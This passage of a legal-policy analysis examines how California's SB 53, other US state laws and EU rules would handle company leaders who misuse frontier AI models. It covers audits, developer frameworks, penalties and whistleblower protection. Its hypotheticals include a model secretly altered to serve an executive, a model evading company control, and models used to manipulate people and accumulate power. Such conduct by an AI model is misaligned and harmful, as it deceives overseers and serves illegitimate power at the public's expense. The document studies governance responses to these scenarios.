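The resulting recommendations, published in November, call for independent testing to continue "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), so a developer couldn't avoid it by never releasing a model. Licensed verifiers would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning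 auditors itself, and that it be able to revoke the licences of those who lose their independence. The proposals deal only with catastrophic risk and bind no one until the legislature acts.

The table compares the checks. Its last column concerns a leader's own use of an unreleased model.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker can see | Whether it covers leaders' own use |
|---|---|---|---|
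| Summaries to Cal OES | No outside checker; the developer writes them | The developer's summary | Only if the company assessed it as a catastrophic risk |
| New York's register | The state runs it | The developer's identity and main owners | No |
| Illinois's annual audit, from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Internal controls | Depends on whether the controls bind leaders |
| California's registered auditors | Normally the developer, if it wants an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | Only as far as state law requires such controls |
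| Embedded evaluators | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | Depends on the company's terms |
| California's proposed verifiers | Possibly the state | Models at every stage, with "sufficient access" | Only where the risk is catastrophic |

Having the state assign auditors would help most when a chief executive would otherwise pick a friendly firm. It wouldn't help with the slow-accumulation case unless the legislature also broadened what the audit covers. An auditor looking for catastrophic risk could see the trading in the company's records and have no reason to mention it.

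### What the developers' own rules cover

SB 53 lets each company decide most of what goes in its framework, so what an auditor would check depends largely on the company's own rules. The leading developers had published such rules before the act required them, and some of those rules deal with internal use.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covered important AI agents used only inside the company if they were a substantial advance in capability. It tracked risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. An internal group advised on whether the safeguards were good enough, and the chief executive or someone he designated made the final decision, which the board could reverse. This arrangement is normal for ordinary risks, but in the break-in case the person with the final say over safeguards would be the one misusing the model, and the board could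 overrule him only if it knew about the misuse.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The leaders in the slow-accumulation case rely on this ability. But the review of internal use concerned research ability, and six people using a model for politics would hardly count as large-scale.

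Anthropic's documents show the difference between securing a model against insiders and instructing it to resist them. In May 2025, the company amended its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the security standard then in force was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, including people with lasting access to systems that process the weights. An executive who alters a model would probably count as such an insider. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that instructs its model Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Few developers' documents address the problem so directly. But the constitution covers Anthropic's generally available models and not every specialised one, so a helpful-only version might not follow it.

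Developers often change their own safety rules. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. In May, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, which Mondaq describes as designed to align with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In August, OpenAI said it would revise its safety rules, according to Axios. The reports that accompany models can cover internal use only briefly, as OpenAI's system card for Astra did.

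### Whether a promise about power is enforceable

A developer might write in its published framework that no officer may use its models to gain illegitimate power. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but it might not be able to enforce this promise. The act defines a framework by catastrophic risk, so the company could argue that a promise about some other danger isn't legally part of the framework, even if it appears in the same document.

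The Attorney General could reply that the company chose to publish one document under one title, and that the public can't be expected to work out which of its promises are binding. The instruction to construe the act liberally supports this reply a little. But the company has the stronger argument where a promise has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because the definition is explicit. The narrow reading also has a practical advantage, because if every extra promise exposed a company to penalties, its lawyers would advise it to promise less.

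A promise about procedure is much easier to enforce than one about power. Suppose the framework requires two people to approve any use of a helpful-only model, because such a model could help someone make a pathogen. The rule manages a catastrophic risk, so it is part of the framework on either reading. If the leaders use the model without that approval to plan a political campaign, they break the rule, even though the campaign isn't a catastrophic risk. The act could therefore reach some of the conduct in the slow-accumulation case, if the rule exists and someone discovers the breach.

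If a company breaks a promise that appears only in the constitution guiding a model's training, it wouldn't breach its framework unless the framework required it to follow the constitution.

### Misleading statements and the $1 million cap

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also must not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it should cover a false summary sent to Cal OES in confidence. It doesn't cover a false claim that a company's leaders never use its models for politics, unless the claim is also about catastrophic risk or the framework.

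There is an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It may apply even when an executive has deceived his own staff, because the compliance officer who reports that nobody has altered the weights believes it and may have good grounds to. The state would then have to argue that the executive's knowledge counts as the company's, though it would want to argue the opposite to show that a model had evaded the company's control.

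If the state proves a violation, the penalty depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. A model that earns $4 billion a year makes that much in a little over two hours. Suppose the company sent Cal OES a false summary in each of four quarters, and a court counted each one as three violations (a defective document, a misleading statement and a breach of the framework). The twelve violations would cost at most $12 million, or 0.3% of the year's gain. Under New York and Illinois law, which set higher penalties for later violations, they would cost up to $34 million, still less than 1%. These sums assume that the summaries were false about a catastrophic risk, and the trading and persuasion alone probably wouldn't be one.

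Kwon and Casper mention stronger sanctions, including fines that rise with a company's revenue and a ban on releasing models until the company complies internally. They also suggest personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what internal systems can do or how the company uses them. Personal liability would fit the problem best, since SB 53's penalties fall on the company even when a leader has deceived it. But Kwon and Casper point out that penalties work only if someone detects the violation.

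California's suit against OpenAI shows that the state needn't rely on SB 53 alone. The act preserves duties under other laws, and the caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Attorney General alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. A company that published a promise about its leaders' use of models and secretly broke it might face a similar claim, even if the promise wasn't part of a framework. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from practices the state calls risky. In the slow-accumulation case, that remedy could in principle cover the whole $4 billion, but the state would have to show that the leaders had earned it by deceiving people or breaking some other law.

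## Which employees could safely report it

American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so an employee who reports the chief executive needs a law against retaliation. California has two relevant laws. SB 53 protects a small group of employees who report serious dangers from AI, even if the company has broken no law. An older statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in general, but only when they report a suspected breach of law. Hacking is a crime, so section 1102.5 would protect almost any employee who reported the break-in. In the slow-accumulation case, where much of the trading and persuasion may be lawful, even a safety specialist might have no protection.

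### Who can report under SB 53, and what

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. They prohibit a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, and from using a policy or contract to prevent those disclosures. According to the text in AGORA, covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

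A safety evaluator, who tests models for dangerous abilities, clearly fits the definition, but it is uncertain who else does. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that the definition could include anyone who works on information security. Under this part of the act, unauthorized changes to a model's weights are a critical safety incident if they damage property, whereas a developer must report such changes to the state only if they cause death or injury. On a narrow reading, the definition might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. Before reporting anything, an employee has to guess which reading a court would adopt.

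She must also have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals either a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers, such as a false statement about safety or a breach of the company's own framework. A reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong.

Qualifying for protection is harder for an employee who reports a danger than for one who reports a violation, because "catastrophic risk" keeps its narrow meaning here and so excludes a cyberattack that a person supervises. The danger must also be to public health or safety, even though a catastrophic risk can consist entirely of property loss. If a model working unsupervised could cost rival companies $2 billion without endangering anyone, an evaluator who warned of it might not qualify on this ground.

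Employees covered by SB 53 can report a danger or a violation before it has hurt anybody. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the bill's passage, reported in December 2025 that the act largely fails to protect employees who speak up before harm occurs, but that conclusion is too pessimistic. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that term only determines which employees the act covers. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough. The act requires reasonable cause, not proof, but she is right that few employees could estimate a novel risk with any confidence.

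### Where the report can go

SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include the press or the victims, so an evaluator who warned a rival company that it was under attack would have no protection under this section. LawAI adds that the act doesn't expressly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent.

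Two of the permitted recipients, the Attorney General and federal authorities, are loosely defined. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The answer makes little practical difference, because the federal Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. She also asks whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. This matters more, because an employee who alerted Congress to a developer's political ambitions would be taking a legal risk.

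Surprisingly, SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover reports to Cal OES, even though it receives the company's own reports. An employee can still report a violation of SB 53 to Cal OES under the older statute, which covers government agencies in general. But if she reports only a danger, she has to go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. LawAI warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger when nobody has broken the law.

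Telling a superior counts as a protected disclosure, but in the three running cases the superior may be the wrongdoer or someone whose job depends on the wrongdoer.

### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer doesn't have to share it with that person.

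This exception was evidently written for cases like these, but it applies only when a report accuses someone. Suppose an evaluator discovers that someone has altered a model's weights but doesn't know who did it. Her report names nobody, so the company must share it with every officer, including the executive who made the change. Even when a report does accuse someone, the act only removes the company's duty to show that person the report and doesn't forbid the company from doing so.

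Anonymity may not last either. LawAI notes that the act doesn't expressly bar companies from trying to identify reporters, and that identification is easier when only a few people may use the channel. If six people know about a model and only two of them work on safety, the accused executive has two people to suspect. A channel run by the company's own lawyers would not reassure many employees.

An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but she is protected against retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still lose her job if the company discovers her identity.

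### What she can win in court

If a covered employee sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. That is hard to prove when a company dismisses an evaluator shortly after she accuses its chief executive.

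She can also ask for an injunction before the case is decided. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rule, and must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from reporting. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. An injunction may be the act's most useful remedy, since an employee who keeps her access to the company's systems can still see what its leaders are doing.

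The financial provisions are weaker. LawAI puts the penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. In the slow-accumulation case, the model earns $10,000 in about 80 seconds. An employee who wins her case can recover her lawyers' fees, but Luskin objects that the act doesn't specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. Luskin also points out that California's courts already allow employees to sue over dismissals that violate public policy, so they have another route to compensation.

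### The older law for all employees

Section 1102.5 protects employees whatever their job. According to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She can report to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 is a state statute, so any employee can report a violation of it. A receptionist with good reason to think the company had lied to Cal OES would be as well protected as the head of safety.

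The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. An engineer could refuse an order to connect an unreleased model to a rival's network and be protected even if she never reported the order.

Complaining directly to the wrongdoer can be a protected disclosure too. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a nightclub worker told the owner that he owed her wages, and he fired her. California's Supreme Court held that an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it. An engineer who tells the chief executive that his hacking is illegal would therefore be protected, although she would also be warning him.

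The section doesn't apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. This exception matters in an AI company because almost everything about an unreleased model is arguably a trade secret. The company could say that it dismissed her for what she revealed about the model and not for reporting a crime. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But it doesn't expressly forbid dismissing them. SB 53's own protection has no trade-secret exception, which is an advantage of being a covered employee.

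### Three employees, three cases

The table shows how both California laws apply to a safety evaluator, a member of the company's trading team and an independent contractor who tests models, assuming each makes a report to the Attorney General.

| | Break-in | Hidden loyalty | Slow accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Protected when reporting the crime | Probably protected, as a breach of the framework or a model evading control | Not protected, unless she reasonably suspects a breach of law |
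| Trading team member | Protected when reporting the crime | Protected only if he reasonably suspects a breach of law | Not protected, unless he reasonably suspects a breach of law |
| Contractor | Protected only if the law treats the contractor as an employee | The same | Not protected, unless an employee in law who reasonably suspects a breach |

In the break-in case, the attack may fall outside SB 53 because the chief executive supervised the model, but it is still a crime. The evaluator and the trader can both rely on section 1102.5.

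The hidden-loyalty case is less certain. If the company's framework requires two people to approve changes to the weights and the executive acted alone, any employee can report the breach. If the framework lets him approve changes himself, the evaluator could still argue that the model is evading the company's control and poses a danger to public safety. She needs only a reasonable belief, which helps her while the meaning of "control" remains unsettled. The trader can't make the evaluator's argument if his job has nothing to do with critical safety incidents. He could report a suspected computer crime, but an executive's disloyalty to his company may not be enough, because much of the law on it comes from court decisions rather than statutes or rules. The state's whistleblower hotline accepts calls about breaches of duty to shareholders, according to the California Assembly Committee on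 Privacy and Consumer Protection, but that doesn't mean the caller's job is protected.

In the slow-accumulation case, "our leaders are becoming too powerful" doesn't describe a violation of law or a catastrophic risk. An evaluator who reported that, accurately and with documents, could lose her job. A trader who reasonably suspected that the model was using customers' confidential plans would be better protected, even if he turned out to be wrong. So would an employee who knew that the leaders had used a helpful-only model without an approval the framework required. Kwon and Casper observe that whistleblowing depends on insiders who recognise a problem and understand its regulatory significance. Here, the trader might see only a very profitable strategy, and the persuasion staff only an effective campaign.

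Whether a contractor is protected depends on the details of the job. A workplace notice, CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, defines an employee under section 1102.5 as "any person employed by an employer", which would normally exclude a self-employed tester. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. The section also defines "employer" to include some businesses that obtain workers from a staffing agency, so certain agency workers could have a claim against the AI company. Critics of SB 53 often describe all contractors as unprotected, which is slightly too broad, but few contractors could be sure of protection in advance.

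### How SB 53's protection shrank

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower definition to amendments made between September 2 and September 5, 2025, shortly before the final votes. The Assembly committee notes that, as a result, the act does not protect outside auditors or "red-teamers", who attack a model to find dangerous behaviour.

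These exclusions went against the advice of the expert group Governor Newsom had convened, which recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the narrowing "concerning". The narrowing excluded people who may know a great deal about unreleased models, since AI companies often employ contractors to test them.

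Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise, telling the newspaper that if too many people had the protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. He said the sponsors wanted to protect the public while taking seriously the developers' fears about their trade secrets and about being dragged into disputes "in public or in private". Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to say who had taken part in the negotiations.

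Gandhi's concern about trade secrets is legitimate, but restricting who may report is a poor way to address it. The act already limits where a report can go and exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. A contractor who took a confidential report to the Attorney General would reveal no more to the public than an employee would. Restricting who may report makes more sense as a way to reduce weak complaints, though the requirement of reasonable cause already discourages some of these.

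In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduces, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that existing law already covered AI whistleblowers and that one industry shouldn't have its own rules. They are largely right about the break-in, since section 1102.5 protects the people who report it. But they also cite the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health or safety, and that law's main whistleblower provision concerns fraud and violations of securities rules. SB 53 added some protection for reporting dangers that break no law, which section 1102.5 does not cover.

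### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally had a section protecting employees, contractors and subcontractors. The March 2026 amendment removed it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Kwon and Casper studied the act before that amendment and already listed it as having no whistleblower protections.

New York's workers have more protection than this suggests. Since January 2022, an amended section 740 of the state's Labor Law has protected more people and covered more activities, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Expands Whistleblower Protections* (2022) explains. It now includes former employees and many independent contractors. It protects reports of a suspected breach of law, or of what the person reasonably believes is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of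 deaths. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress, but they usually have to make a good-faith effort to notify the employer first. That is difficult when the report concerns the chief executive, but the law waives the requirement in several situations, such as when the worker reasonably fears that reporting internally would lead to the destruction of evidence.

A contractor in Manhattan who discovered a dangerous hidden loyalty would therefore have a stronger claim than one in San Francisco, even though California's AI law mentions whistleblowers and New York's doesn't. Neither would have much of a claim in the slow-accumulation case, because political influence is not ordinarily a danger to health or safety.

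Illinois followed California's approach. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the state's act gives "covered employees" whistleblower protections and an internal reporting process. The act creates no private right of action, according to the bill's summary, so an employee who suffered retaliation might be unable to sue under it. But the state's general Whistleblower Act, expanded from January 2025, allows employees to sue and protects good-faith reports of breaches of law or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

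The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. According to Luskin, it covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and sets no threshold of deaths or financial loss. It would protect good-faith reports of violations and security weaknesses, and override agreements that force employees into private arbitration. It also covers a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An evaluator might argue that a company's secret control over a model used by the military was a danger to national security, an argument that SB 53 doesn't allow. The bill still wouldn't cover lawful trading. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

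### The European Union

The EU AI Act relies on the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive rather than whistleblower rules of its own. Article 87, which applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act, took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models. Before then, someone who reported an AI developer had the directive's protection only if the report concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or personal data.

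The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees and former staff who learned of a breach through their work. LawAI notes that it also protects family members, whom SB 53 does not cover. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the directive covers it. If they suffer retaliation after reporting, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons.

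The directive also protects people who go public, including to the press, if the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time, if the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities risks retaliation or is unlikely to succeed, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence. California's laws have no equivalent provision.

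The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers on November 24, 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use it to report suspected infringements by that provider, in any official EU language. They can remain anonymous and answer the office's follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. But the channel is for reporting breaches of the AI Act, and it is unclear whether the Act covers models that never reach the European market. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who are reasonably mistaken about whether a breach falls within its scope. It also defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, so an engineer could argue that keeping a dangerous model off the market to escape oversight is a breach.

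An employee in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but the directive would probably not protect her from being fired. It takes effect through the national laws of the member states, and a California court would normally apply California law to her dismissal. Section 1102.5 wouldn't protect her if she reported only a breach of EU law, because it covers violations of American statutes and rules. If the same facts also amounted to hacking under American law, she would be safer reporting them to an American agency.

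An engineer in a developer's Dublin office has much better protection. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, which implements the directive, covers contractors as well as employees and applies to wrongdoing wherever it occurs and whichever country's law it breaks. She could report the break-in even if the chief executive ordered it in California and every victim was American. But this protection helps only if the company's leaders let her see the model.

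### Known cases

There appears to be no public record of a frontier developer's employee relying on SB 53's protection or using the AI Office's channel. This is weak evidence that nobody has, since both routes are designed to be confidential. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports every year, which should at least show whether people are using the act.

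The closest recent example comes from robotics. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian company Figure AI, sued the company for retaliation. He alleged that Figure dismissed him after he warned its executives that its humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure replied that it dismissed him for poor performance. The rules on burden of proof are meant to resolve this kind of dispute.

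Earlier whistleblowers at AI companies mostly resigned before they spoke. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate committee that departing staff risked losing all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 now prohibits contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. The San Francisco Public Press points out that the act doesn't address the clawback of equity, but taking back an employee's shares because she had reported to the Attorney General would be hard to describe as anything but retaliation. The act's protections would not cover an employee who took the same information to a newspaper.
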